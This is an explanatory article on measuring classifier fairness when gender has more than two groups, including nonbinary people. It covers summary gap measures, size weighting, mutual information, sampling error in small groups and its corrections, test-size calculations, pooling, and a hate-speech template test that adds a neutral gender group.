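- The largest pairwise gap is the difference between the highest and the lowest group rate. Here it is 82 − 60 = 22 points.
- The mean deviation is the average distance of the groups from the average rate, with every group counting equally. The average of 80, 82 and 60 is 74, the distances are 6, 8 and 14, and their mean is 9.3 points.
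- The size-weighted deviation uses the rate for all 10,000 surgeons, 80.8 percent, as the average and multiplies each group's distance by its share. This gives 0.49 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 1.2 + 0.01 × 20.8 = 1.2 points.

The mean deviation also depends on which average the groups are compared with. Monnier and colleagues describe comparing each group with the mean of all groups, but their printed formula uses the overall rate, which gives large groups more weight. Using the overall rate as the reference, with no other weighting, would change the mean deviation in the example from 9.3 points to 7.6.

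The measures respond to different changes:

| Rates of women, men and nonbinary people | Largest gap | Mean deviation | Size-weighted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 82, 60 | 22.0 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| 80, 82, 0 | 82.0 | 36.0 | 1.8 |
| 62, 82, 60 | 22.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 80, 82, nonbinary people dropped | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the classifier finds none of the nonbinary surgeons. The size-weighted deviation rises by only 0.6 points, while the largest gap and the mean deviation roughly quadruple. In the third row, the classifier gets much worse for women and misses 882 more surgeons, but only the size-weighted deviation changes.

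The largest gap suits people who think that no group, however small, should fare much worse than another. But it depends on only two groups at a time, and it shrinks when a system gets worse for the group that does best. If the classifier found only 60 percent of the people in every group, the largest gap would be zero, though no group would be better off. The mean deviation takes all groups into account and gives a group of 100 people the same influence as a group of 5,000, which some will see as its main advantage and others as a defect. The size-weighted deviation is closer to a count of the people affected and is less vulnerable to chance results in small groups, but it shows very little about those groups.

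Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, suggest requiring every group's rate to be good enough, rather than requiring equal rates. With a minimum of 70 percent, the classifier would fail because its rate for nonbinary surgeons is too low, and lowering its rate for men could not make it pass.

Monnier and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter. They made up several sets of rates for four groups, and in every set the lowest rate is 10 percent and the highest is 90 percent. In one set, three groups have the same rate and the fourth has a very different one. In another, all four rates differ. The largest gap is 80 points in every set, but other measures distinguish between the sets, and no two of the four measures they compared ranked them the same way.

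They then trained seven standard models on Adult, a dataset drawn from US census records, and compared true positive rates across ten groups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest by at least one measure. A support vector classifier had the smallest maximum gap but the largest share of gaps above a fixed limit. A decision tree did poorly on the sum of its gaps but had the fewest gaps above 20 points.

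The disagreement between measures tends to grow with the number of groups. For 1,000 random sets of rates, the rank correlations between measures ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight (1 means identical rankings). These simulations weighted all groups equally, whereas in the example, weighting causes most of the difference, even with only three groups.

Monnier and colleagues argue that people often need a single score, for instance to choose among many models automatically. That is reasonable with ten or twenty groups, but a study with three gender groups has only three rates and can print them next to the group sizes. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer, which would not be possible from a summary measure alone because the three rates can't be recovered from it.

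### Weighting by size, and the lemma of Leteno and colleagues

Size-weighting is not always visible in a method's description. Leteno and colleagues train their classifiers to reduce a measure of how strongly predictions and gender are related. The measure is the Wasserstein distance between the actual joint distribution of predictions and gender and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. It is zero when predictions and gender are independent.

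Their Lemma 1 connects this measure to the usual fairness criteria. For equal opportunity, it can be written as:

dependency = c × Σ P(A = a | Y = y) × |rate of group a − overall rate|

The sum is over all groups, and P(A = a | Y = y) is the share of group a among the people whose true class is y. The constant c depends only on the distance measure and is √2 ≈ 1.41 for Euclidean distance. The dependency is exactly c times the size-weighted deviation, or 1.41 × 0.012 = 0.017 in the example.

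In the proof, each label is coded so that any two different labels are equally far apart, and the work therefore depends only on how much probability has to move. Both distributions contain the same proportion of each gender, so the solution that takes the least work changes predictions within each group and never moves probability from one gender to another. The work needed for a group is then proportional to its distance from the overall rate, weighted by its share of the people, because a group with 1 percent of the people has only 1 percent of the probability to move.

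This weighting causes no problem with two groups. If one group has share p and the other 1 − p, the weighted sum equals 2p(1 − p) times the gap between them. With equal shares that is half the gap, so reducing the dependency reduces the gap in proportion. Women and men are close to equal in number in Bias in Bios as a whole, though not in every occupation.

The same formula gives a much smaller result when one group is small. Suppose women and men have the same rate, and nonbinary people, who make up 1 percent of the population, have a different one. The weighted sum is then 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02, times the gap between the two rates. Even if the classifier found every woman and man and no nonbinary person, the sum would be below 2 points. A gap of 25 points for this group adds about as much as a gap of 1 point between two equal halves of the population. If a training method works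 by reducing this sum, improving the rate for the smaller group therefore contributes little.

This is a reason to be careful, but it does not prove that the method fails small groups. Leteno and colleagues minimize the quantity in Lemma 1 only indirectly, through a related dependency between the internal representations of two neural networks, one trained to predict occupation and the other to predict gender. Changes that help women might also help nonbinary people, but their experiments included only women and men, so they cannot show whether this happens. Their published fairness score does not use the size weights, but it covers only two groups.

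According to a second lemma in the same paper, the dependency on true gender is at most the dependency on the gender guessed by a network plus 2c times the share of people whose gender the network guesses wrongly. A network that can answer only "woman" or "man" is wrong about every nonbinary person. If nonbinary people are 1 percent of the total and all other guesses are correct, the extra term is 2 × 1.41 × 0.01 = 0.028. A group of this size can add at most about that much to the dependency when the other groups have equal rates, so the lemma still holds but offers nonbinary people practically no protection.

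Himmelreich and colleagues criticize a similar weighting in a fairness criterion by Kearns and colleagues. That criterion multiplies each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's share, and a classifier passes only if every product is below a tolerance. In the example, the products are 0.4 points for women, 0.6 for men and 0.2 for nonbinary people. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, the classifier would fail because of the product for men, who do best, while the product for nonbinary surgeons, who do worst by far, would be within the tolerance.

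With a tolerance of 1 point, any group that makes up less than 1 percent of the data passes automatically. Even if its rate were zero and everyone else's were 100 percent, the gap multiplied by the group's share would be under the limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that a fairness standard should not be lower for some groups than for others, especially since the small groups in a dataset often include people who already face discrimination. A dataset can also underrepresent a group that is large in the population.

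Kearns and colleagues use the weights because estimates for small groups are uncertain, and a rule that treated them like estimates for large groups would raise many false alarms. This is a good reason to be cautious about what the data show, but not to accept a larger real gap for a small group.

The weights also give researchers who want a good result a reason not to look for more members of a small group. Himmelreich and colleagues imagine a system with an overall rate of 85 percent and a rate of 15 percent for one group, a gap of 0.7. If the group is 1 percent of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If researchers collect more data and the group's share rises to 20 percent, the weighted gap is 0.14 (the paper prints .014 by mistake). With a tolerance of 0.05, the system passes on the original data and fails on the larger dataset, though it treats the group exactly as before.

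Dropping a group altogether can make a system look fairer under any of the measures discussed here. In the example, it cuts the largest gap from 22 to 2 points, the mean deviation from 9.3 to 1.0 and the size-weighted deviation from 1.2 to 1.0.

### Mutual information

Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, propose mutual information as another measure that works for any number of groups. It expresses how much one learns about a person's group from the system's treatment of that person. For equal opportunity, the calculation includes only people who truly belong to the class:

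I(A; Ŷ) = Σ P(a, ŷ) × log [ P(a, ŷ) / (P(a) × P(ŷ)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of group and prediction. If group and prediction are independent, P(a, ŷ) equals P(a) × P(ŷ), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. Any dependence makes the total positive. Researchers do not have to choose a reference group or compare groups in pairs, and the same formula works for predictions with more than two possible values.

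Mutual information also weights groups by size, but a group's contribution grows roughly with the square of its distance from the overall rate. In the example, mutual information is about 0.0015 with natural logarithms. The nonbinary surgeons account for 77 percent of it, compared with only 17 percent of the size-weighted deviation. Dropping them lowers mutual information to about 0.0003.

This seems like an advantage over the size-weighted deviation, but the number is hard to interpret. Few readers would know whether 0.0015 is large, and they could not tell from it that the classifier misses 40 percent of one group. Monnier and colleagues warn that raw values for different fairness criteria are generally not on the same scale.

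*MIFair* also uses its mutual information measure in training, to penalize models whose predictions depend on the group. It compares this method with an older one, which penalizes the sum of the groups' distances from the overall rate, on the Adult dataset with 20 groups. At the strongest penalty listed, the older method had the lower sum (0.081 against 0.191) and *MIFair* had slightly lower mutual information (0.0045 against 0.0054), so each looks fairer by its own measure. *MIFair* was much more accurate, at 78.8 percent against 60.2 percent.

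Its results were weaker for equal opportunity, which uses only the high-income people in Adult, roughly one in four, and so leaves little data for small groups. The weaker results appeared mainly in groups labeled "Non-White", which is itself a merged category. The paper's main experiments on Adult reduce race to "White" and "Non-White", even though its measure can handle more values.

### Merging outcomes instead of genders

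Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements of how merging affects fairness results in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. They merged the outcomes that a system predicts, left the groups of people unchanged, and used tables of personal data instead of text. Their figures therefore do not show what happens when researchers merge genders in a text dataset, but part of the reasoning applies to both kinds of merging.

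They define a worst-case measure for any number of groups and outcomes:

max over k, j, a and b of | P(k, j, a) − P(k, j, b) |

Here a and b are two groups, k is a predicted outcome and j is a true outcome. Under equalized odds, P is the probability that the system predicts k for a member of the group whose true outcome is j. Under demographic parity, P is the share of the group for whom the system predicts k, regardless of true outcome. Another criterion compares people only within the same category of a legitimate factor, such as qualifications. The formula takes the largest difference over all outcomes and all pairs of groups, so it extends the largest pairwise gap to systems with several outcomes.

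Grazioso and colleagues trained random forests on two datasets with three outcomes each. For the Adult dataset, they defined the outcomes themselves as low income with low education, low income with high education, and high income. The other dataset records whether students dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated. The researchers measured fairness with all three outcomes, and then with one outcome against the other two combined. They combined outcomes in two ways, by merging them in the finished predictions and by training a new model on merged outcomes.

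These are the demographic parity gaps between women and men on Adult:

| Outcomes | Merged after prediction | Merged before training |
|---|---|---|
| Low income and low education against the rest | 4.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Low income and high education against the rest | 32.3 points | 34.5 points |
| High income against the rest | 27.4 points | 26.1 points |
| All three kept separate | 32.3 points | 32.3 points |

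Someone who tested only the first of these pairs would find a small gap and miss a large one. The middle column follows from the fact that the shares of the three predictions add up to 100 percent within each sex. If one sex gets one prediction more often, it must get the other two less often in total, so the gaps of 4.9 and 27.4 points in one direction add up to the 32.3 points in the other. Merging after prediction gives the full worst-case gap only if the outcome left on its own is the one with the largest gap.

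In the student data, the groups were the four combinations of gender and international status. The largest understatement, about 0.40, was in predictive parity, which requires predictions to be equally reliable for every group. The worst-case difference was 0.633 with three outcomes and 0.235 for a model trained to distinguish dropouts from everyone else. Some of these groups are probably small, so chance may have inflated the larger figure.

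The largest overstatement was 0.161, for a model trained to distinguish enrolled students from the rest. The largest difference in accuracy between groups was 0.404 for this model and 0.243 with three outcomes. Only about 18 percent of the students were still enrolled, and the model classified 42 percent of them correctly, compared with 92 percent of the others. Its accuracy for a group therefore depended heavily on the share of that group still enrolled.

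Merging genders can understate a gap for the same reason merging outcomes can, because both average a large difference with smaller ones. The overstatement has no direct counterpart, because merging outcomes changes what counts as an error. Confusing two merged outcomes no longer counts as one. Merging genders in a finished set of results doesn't change which predictions are right, and the merged rate stays between the original ones. The gap between the two classes can be larger than the gap between women and men, as the 2.4 points in the example show, but never larger than the largest gap among the three separate groups.

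Researchers can also compare each category with the rest. For the invented classifier, the gap is 2.4 points for men and 1.6 points for women, the same values as the two ways of merging. For nonbinary people it is 21.0 points, but researchers can measure this gap only if the dataset records who is nonbinary.

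## Errors in the estimate when a group is small

A dataset that records who is nonbinary may still contain very few nonbinary people, and chance alone can produce a large gap between groups. Suppose that, in the long run, a classifier finds 80 percent of the members of a class in each group: women, men and nonbinary people. Researchers test it on 5,000 women, 5,000 men and 25 nonbinary people, all of whom belong to the class.

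The measured rates will differ somewhat from 80 percent. The typical size of the deviation, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a group of n people with a true rate p. That is 0.6 points each for the women and the men, and 8 points for the nonbinary people. Over many datasets like this one, the measured gap between women and men would average about 0.6 points, and the largest gap among the three groups about 6.7 points.

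With only 25 nonbinary people in the group, each one counts for 4 percentage points of the group's rate. The classifier should find 20 of them, but it will find exactly 20 in only about one dataset in five. If it finds 18 or 22, the largest gap is about 8 points, and a gap of about that size or larger will appear in 45 percent of datasets.

These errors do not cancel out over repeated tests, because the largest gap is positive whichever group does better. Adding the 25 people therefore makes the same classifier look less fair on average.

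### Subtracting the sampling error

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the largest gap and the mean deviation. In one simulation, they divided about 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. Every measure was too high on average, and the error grew as the number of groups increased and each group got smaller. A classifier can therefore seem less fair across languages than across age groups merely because the data contain more languages.

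For one measure, the variance of the group rates, they give the size of the error exactly:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

E[M(Y)] = M(μ) + (1/K) × Σ σₖ²

Here M is the variance between groups, K is the number of groups, Y is the measured rates, μ is the true rates, and σₖ is the standard error for group k. In the example, the true variance between groups is zero and the average sampling variance is (0.000032 + 0.000032 + 0.0064) / 3 = 0.0022, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The nonbinary group, which makes up 0.25 percent of the people, contributes 99 percent of this sampling variance.

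The correction is to estimate the average sampling variance and subtract it:

corrected variance = max(0, M(Y) − (1/K) × Σ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ)

If the measured rates are 80, 80 and 72 percent, the observed variance is 0.0021 and the estimated sampling variance is 0.0027, so the corrected variance is zero. If the classifier finds only 15 of the 25 nonbinary people, a rate of 60 percent, the observed variance is 0.0133 and the corrected variance is 0.0101, so most of the variance remains after the correction.

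The correction has two weaknesses. Replacing negative results with zero makes the estimate slightly too high when the true variance is close to zero. The formula for the sampling variance also gives zero for any group with a measured rate of 0 or 100 percent, however small the group is. For example, with five people and a true rate of 80 percent, the classifier finds all five in about a third of samples. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which proposes a training method that ignores gaps small enough to be due to chance, compared two test statistics on the Adult census data. In groups with fewer than ten relevant people, the statistic that uses this kind of standard error overstated the evidence for a gap about fortyfold in the most extreme cases.

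### Why ordinary bootstrap intervals fail

Researchers often use the bootstrap to show how uncertain a result is. They draw people at random from each group in the test data, allowing repeats, until they have as many as the group originally had, and then recalculate the measure. They repeat both steps hundreds of times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

For the variance between groups, this range is too high. The original data already contain sampling error, and every redraw adds more. If a group's true rate is μ, the sampling variance of a redrawn rate is

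2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

which is nearly twice the original μ(1 − μ)/n. The simple correction removes only about half of it. Lum and colleagues therefore propose a doubly corrected estimator, which subtracts the full amount from each redraw, using the redrawn rate Y\* in place of μ.

They tested the intervals in simulations with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. The true rates were either all 80 percent or spread evenly from 10 to 90 percent. A 95 percent interval should contain the true variance in about 95 percent of the simulations:

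| Setting | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Doubly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The doubly corrected intervals are clearly better, but the simulations do not show that they would work as well in a gender test with one tiny group. The result of such a test depends almost entirely on a single uncertain rate, which makes it very different from a test with 100 groups.

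Lum and colleagues also trained a classifier on Adult and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest racial group made up 0.9 percent of the test data and the smallest age group 0.1 percent, or about 15 people. An uncorrected variance is positive whenever the measured rates differ at all, so its interval will hardly ever include zero, even if the system treats every group alike. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of unequal treatment, but the doubly corrected intervals included it.

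### How many texts a test needs

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculates how large a test set has to be before a measured gap is convincing. The calculation uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits the probability that an average lies far from its true value:

n > (2σ² + 2Cδ/(3γ)) × ln(2/(1 − ρ)) / δ²

In this formula, δ is the measured gap, ρ is the desired confidence, C is the largest possible penalty for one error and γ is the smaller group's share of the data. σ² is the variance, across texts, of each text's penalty divided by its group's share, taken as positive for one group and negative for the other. Ethayarajh assumes the worst case, σ² = (C/γ)².

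The example is a coreference system that is 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on those that do not. With equal numbers of both and C = 1, the formula requires 11,903 sentences for 95 percent confidence. WinoBias, the largest test set of this kind at the time, has 3,160, which is enough only if the gap is at least 9.75 points.

For a group that makes up 1 percent of the data, the same formula requires about 29.5 million texts. Most of that increase comes from the variance assumption, which sets σ² at 10,000. A text from the small group can contribute up to 100, but only one text in a hundred comes from that group, so σ² cannot exceed 1/0.01 + 1/0.99, or about 101. With σ² at 101, the formula requires about 303,000 texts. The problem does not show up in Ethayarajh's example because, with two equal groups, the assumed value and the true maximum are both 4.

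A plain binomial estimate is lower still. If the true rate is around 80 percent and the other group is large enough that its error is negligible, a margin of error of 5 points requires 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 relevant texts from the small group. For the true positive rate, the relevant texts are those that truly belong to the class. If 1 percent of such texts come from the group, researchers drawing them at random need about 24,600.

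| Calculation for a 5-point gap | Two equal groups | One group with 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, with the paper's variance | 11,903 | 29.5 million |
| Bernstein, with the largest possible variance | 11,903 | 303,000 |
| Binomial, with rates near 80 percent | 980 | 24,600 |

Bernstein's inequality requires fewer assumptions, but it is very conservative. Ethayarajh tested it on a dataset of sentence pairs, using genres such as fiction in place of groups of people. The 95 percent intervals contained the true difference every time, even with samples of only 100, so they were probably wider than necessary. The binomial figure seems a better guide for planning, though 246 is a minimum. If the true gap is exactly 5 points, the measured gap will be smaller than 5 points about half the time, and the test will miss it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, a test needs about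 500 relevant texts from the group, or 50,000 drawn at random.

### Gaps that change direction

Small samples are also a problem in tests with only women and men. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) drew 50 random samples from Bias in Bios at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies), keeping the share of women and men in each occupation the same as in the full dataset. For each sample, they trained a copy of DistilBERT, a small language model, on 70 percent of the biographies and tested it on the rest.

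In most samples, the model recognized a larger share of the male surgeons than of the female surgeons, but in some samples of 10,000 and 20,000 it recognized a larger share of the female surgeons. For physicians, most samples had a demographic parity gap in favor of women, but some small ones had a gap in favor of men. A team with only one small sample could have reported either result.

These gaps are calculated from few people. A sample of 10,000 contained 51 female surgeons, so about 15 were in the test data. The models labeled 41 people in that test data as surgeons, compared with 903 in the test data of the largest samples. Jourdan and colleagues also had to exclude 15 of the 28 occupations from one analysis because, for each of these occupations, at least one sample had no predictions of it for women or none for men.

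Each sample produced a new model as well as a new test set, so the study does not separate errors in testing from differences between models. All 50 samples of 120,000 come from fewer than 400,000 biographies, so they overlap heavily, which makes results from large samples look somewhat more stable than they are.

Demographic parity gaps varied much less than gaps in the true positive rate, and Jourdan and colleagues recommend demographic parity for small samples. This recommendation is not very convincing, because only a few percent of people are surgeons, so the rates are small and the gaps between them can hardly be large. The researchers themselves warn in their limitations section that choosing a measure by sample size may be inappropriate.

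### Omitting small groups or reporting intervals

Many researchers omit small groups. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, compares selection rates only for groups with at least 100 test records. For error rates, a group also needs at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. Such minimums prevent many false alarms, but they would remove the 25 nonbinary people in the example from the results. Estimates for the remaining groups can still be imprecise. One of the study's comparisons of true positive rates involves a group with 31 relevant hospital stays, and if that group's rate were 80 percent, the margin of error would be 14 percentage points.

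Reporting each group's rate with an interval lets a test include small groups while showing how uncertain their rates are. If a classifier finds 20 of 25 nonbinary people, the Wilson interval, a standard 95 percent interval, runs from 61 to 91 percent. If it finds 4,000 of 5,000 women, the interval runs from 79 to 81 percent. Cheng and Mackey collected 21 professors' biographies with nonbinary pronouns, and a group of that size would have a margin of about 17 points. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which uses hate-speech data, also recommends intervals and caution for groups with few texts.

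Intervals also indicate which conclusions might change when a model is rerun. *Same Model, Different People* reran the same models under different numerical settings and checked whether each gap stayed on the same side of a 5-point limit. Of the 17 gaps whose intervals contained the limit, 6 crossed it in at least one setting, while none of the other 43 gaps did.

The method for calculating the interval should suit the size of the group. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use a normal approximation if the group and the rest of the data each have at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data.

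They also identify a "no-power" zone, in which a group is so small that no result could be significant. If a classifier gives 90 percent of all people a negative prediction, a group needs at least 35 members before a shortage of positive predictions can be significant, even if every member gets a negative prediction. The zone is larger for rare classes. About 3.4 percent of the people in Bias in Bios are surgeons. By the same reasoning, if a classifier predicts "surgeon" at that rate overall but for nobody in a group of 100, the difference would still not be significant.

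### Oversampling and pooling

The most direct solution is to collect more texts from the small group. A researcher who can look for nonbinary authors needs 246 relevant texts for a 5-point margin, instead of 24,600 drawn at random. But the texts have to come from different people. If 25 authors write ten comments each, the 250 comments contain less information than 250 comments by 250 authors, because comments by the same author resemble each other. The source also matters, because a classifier's rate in a forum about gender identity may be quite different from its rate elsewhere.

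Pooling uses data about other groups to make the estimate for a small group less noisy. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, estimate each group's rate with a regression on attributes such as race, age and gender. An estimate for older Hispanic women can draw on data about other older people, other Hispanic people and other women. On samples of 5,000 hospital records divided into 32 groups, this method was much more accurate than calculating each rate separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

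Pooling methods have less information from other groups to use when there are only three gender groups. The James–Stein estimator, an older pooling method that Herlihy and colleagues tested, moves every group's rate toward the overall rate by a factor that contains (number of groups − 3), so with three groups it changes nothing. Dividing people by age or occupation as well would create more groups, but each nonbinary group would be even smaller.

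*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also pools data across organizations that use the same AI model. Each organization shares only its group averages and group sizes, so the texts can stay private. In a test with US census data from 50 states and territories, the typical error was about half that of separate estimates. The method improved on single-organization methods even with data from only one other organization. It could suit several companies that each have a handful of nonbinary users, provided the model performs similarly for those users at every company. Khodak and colleagues checked accuracy only for groups with at least 40 records in the full data, so their results are weak evidence about groups that are still tiny after all the data are combined.

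Pooling can also hide the very gap that researchers are looking for. One simple version is:

pooled estimate = overall rate + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (measured rate − overall rate)

Here τ is the expected standard deviation of true rates between groups, and σ is the group's standard error. Suppose the overall rate is 80 percent, τ is 5 points and σ is 8 points. If the classifier finds 60 percent of the nonbinary people, the pooled estimate is 74 percent. That estimate is better than the raw 60 percent if the 25 people in the test were unusually hard to classify. But if the true rate is 60 percent, the pooled estimate shows a gap of 6 points instead of 20. Khodak and colleagues warn that their own estimates lean toward "less disparity" and should always come with intervals.

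### When a test finds no significant gap

None of these methods can turn 25 people into strong evidence of equal treatment. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* includes an experiment in which a classifier has a true positive rate of 85 percent for a large group and 70 percent for several small ones. This is how often a significance test detected the 15-point gap:

| Design size of the small group | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 120 |
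|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap detected | 9% | 23% | 52% | 58% | 85% | 95% |

A design size of 30 means about 27 people who truly belong to the class, so with 25 nonbinary people the test would miss a 15-point gap about half the time. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, calculates the smallest detectable gap from the number of positive cases in the smallest group, not from the group's total size. With 25 positive cases, a rate near 80 percent and a very large comparison group, the same approach gives a smallest detectable gap of about 22 points.

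Showing that two rates are nearly equal takes a different test. To conclude that a gap is smaller than 5 points, researchers need its entire interval to lie between −5 and 5 points. With rates near 80 percent, this requires about 246 people from the small group, even if the measured gap is zero. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant differences in the share of patients whom a hospital model wrongly passed over, but they called the result inconclusive because the intervals were so wide.

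Himmelreich and colleagues describe two ways to test their minimum standard, which differ in the burden of proof. The "optimist" assumes that every group's rate reaches the minimum unless the data show otherwise, and the "pessimist" assumes that at least one does not. For a measured rate m in a group of n people, the optimist looks at the upper limit and the pessimist at the lower limit of

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

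Suppose a classifier must find at least 70 percent of nonbinary people, and it finds 15 of 25. The confidence limits are 44 and 76 percent, so if only the upper limit has to reach 70 percent, the classifier passes despite missing 40 percent of the group. If it finds 600 of 1,000, the upper limit is 63 percent and it fails. Researchers can therefore benefit from having little data under this rule. If the lower limit has to reach 70 percent, the classifier fails in both cases, and so does one that finds 20 of 25, because its lower limit is 67 percent. This stricter rule may reject a fair classifier, but it gives developers a reason to find more nonbinary people to test it on.

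*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating the result for a small group as unresolved when the gap is not significant, and reporting the group's size, the measured gap, an interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If there is reason to suspect harm, it suggests examining how the system reaches its decisions and which features it uses. For a text classifier, researchers could extend the pronoun swaps of De-Arteaga and colleagues from "she" and "he" to "they". This could reveal a problem with pronouns even if the test data included no nonbinary people, but it would not measure the true positive rate for nonbinary people.

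## Hate-speech classifiers tested with three gender groups

A template test avoids the problem of small groups because researchers write the sentences themselves, putting different identity words into the same patterns. Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, added a gender-neutral group to a template test that had only female and male groups. They found that classifiers that detect abusive tweets treated neutral sentences much like male ones. These classifiers are simple and now outdated, but the study is a good example of what a third group can add to a binary test.

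### Building the third group

The researchers trained their classifiers on three public collections of tweets, each reduced to two classes, abusive and non-abusive:

- Hate Speech has almost 17,000 tweets. The 3,383 sexist and 1,972 racist tweets count as abusive, and the other 11,559 as non-abusive.
- Abusive Tweets has just under 100,000. Hateful and abusive tweets form one class, spam and ordinary tweets the other.
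- Hate Speech and Offensive has almost 25,000, of which 83 percent are hateful or offensive. The researchers kept only a random sample of those, which left a balanced set of 8,305 tweets.

The tweets contained very little gender-neutral language about individuals, so the researchers created some with the Neutral Rewriter, a program that combines fixed rules with a neural network. It turns "she is an actress" into "they are an actor" and "postman" into "mail carrier". The researchers rewrote a random 60 percent of the tweets that the program could change and left the rest unchanged so that the data would still contain gendered words. They replaced the originals with the new versions rather than adding them alongside, because adding altered copies to the training data is itself a way to reduce bias.

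Few tweets had anything to rewrite, so the new versions made up only about 2 to 4 percent of each class. The study gives no results for classifiers trained on the original tweets, so it cannot show whether the rewriting made any difference.

The classifier is a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads each sentence forward and backward. It represents words with word2vec, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it.

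The researchers generated 3,006 test sentences, 1,002 per group, half of them abusive. They used seven patterns, such as "You are a [adjective] [identity term]", and identity terms in sets of three: woman, man and adult; sister, brother and sibling; she, he and they. One set of sentences would be "You are a stupid woman", "You are a stupid man" and "You are a stupid adult". A classifier that ignores gender should give all three about the same score.

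### Measures that need no cutoff

The classifier scores each sentence by how likely it is to be abusive. A platform has to choose a cutoff score to make decisions, and the true positive rate depends on that cutoff. Sobhani and colleagues used measures that don't require a cutoff, taken from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). The measures are versions of AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abusive sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every such pair is in the right order, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

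The three versions draw the two sentences from different places:

- Subgroup AUC takes both sentences from the same group. A low value means that the classifier has trouble recognizing abuse within that group.
- BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) takes the harmless sentence from the group and the abusive one from all the other data. A low value means that harmless sentences about the group score too high, which leads to false alarms.
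- BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) takes the abusive sentence from the group and the harmless one from all the other data. A low value means that abusive sentences about the group score too low, which leads to misses.

These are the results:

| Training data | Group | Subgroup AUC | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate Speech | Female | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| | Male | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
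| | Neutral | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Abusive Tweets | Female | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| | Male | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| | Neutral | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Hate Speech and Offensive | Female | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| | Male | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| | Neutral | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

On the Hate Speech data, the BPSN for women is only 0.58. When a harmless sentence about a woman, such as "You are a kind woman", is paired with an abusive one about somebody else, the classifier gives the harmless sentence the higher score about 42 percent of the time. It also scores abusive sentences about women high, so women have the best BNSP of the three groups. Female words raise the score of any sentence, probably because 63 percent of the abusive tweets in this dataset are sexist, which makes those words good predictors of the abusive label. On the Abusive Tweets data, the groups hardly differ.

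The study also reports the average equality gap, which compares the scores of sentences about one group with the scores of sentences of the same class about the others. Borkan and colleagues define it so that a positive value means the group's scores are higher. Sobhani and colleagues give −0.16 for abusive sentences about women on the Hate Speech data and describe it as a downward shift, but their BPSN and BNSP results both show an upward shift. They may have made the comparison in the opposite direction, which would reverse the sign.

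### What the neutral sentences added

A test with only women and men would have found the main problem, because harmless sentences about women would still have scored too high. But it could not have shown whether the classifier scores women unusually high or men unusually low. The neutral sentences provide a baseline, and on the Hate Speech data they score about the same as the male ones. This suggests that the classifier reacts to female words rather than to gendered words in general.

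On Hate Speech and Offensive, a binary test would miss a gap that appears when neutral sentences are included. Subgroup AUC is 0.89 for both women and men but 0.84 for neutral sentences, so the classifier puts 16 percent of neutral pairs in the wrong order, compared with 11 percent for women and men. The study reports no interval for this difference. The 1,002 neutral sentences come from only seven patterns and 15 identity terms, so a few odd words could account for much of the difference.

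Subgroup AUC for women depends only on sentences about women and stays the same whatever other groups are in the test. BPSN and BNSP compare each group with all the others, so adding a group changes everyone's scores. With three groups of equal size, the women's BPSN is a simple average:

BPSN(women) = ½ × (BPSN against men) + ½ × (BPSN against neutral)

Suppose the BPSN for women is 0.50 when the abusive sentences are about men and 0.66 when they are neutral. A binary test would give 0.50, and a test with three groups would give 0.58. The same classifier would seem to treat women better in the second test. The published 0.58 is an average of this kind, and the paper does not give the two separate scores.

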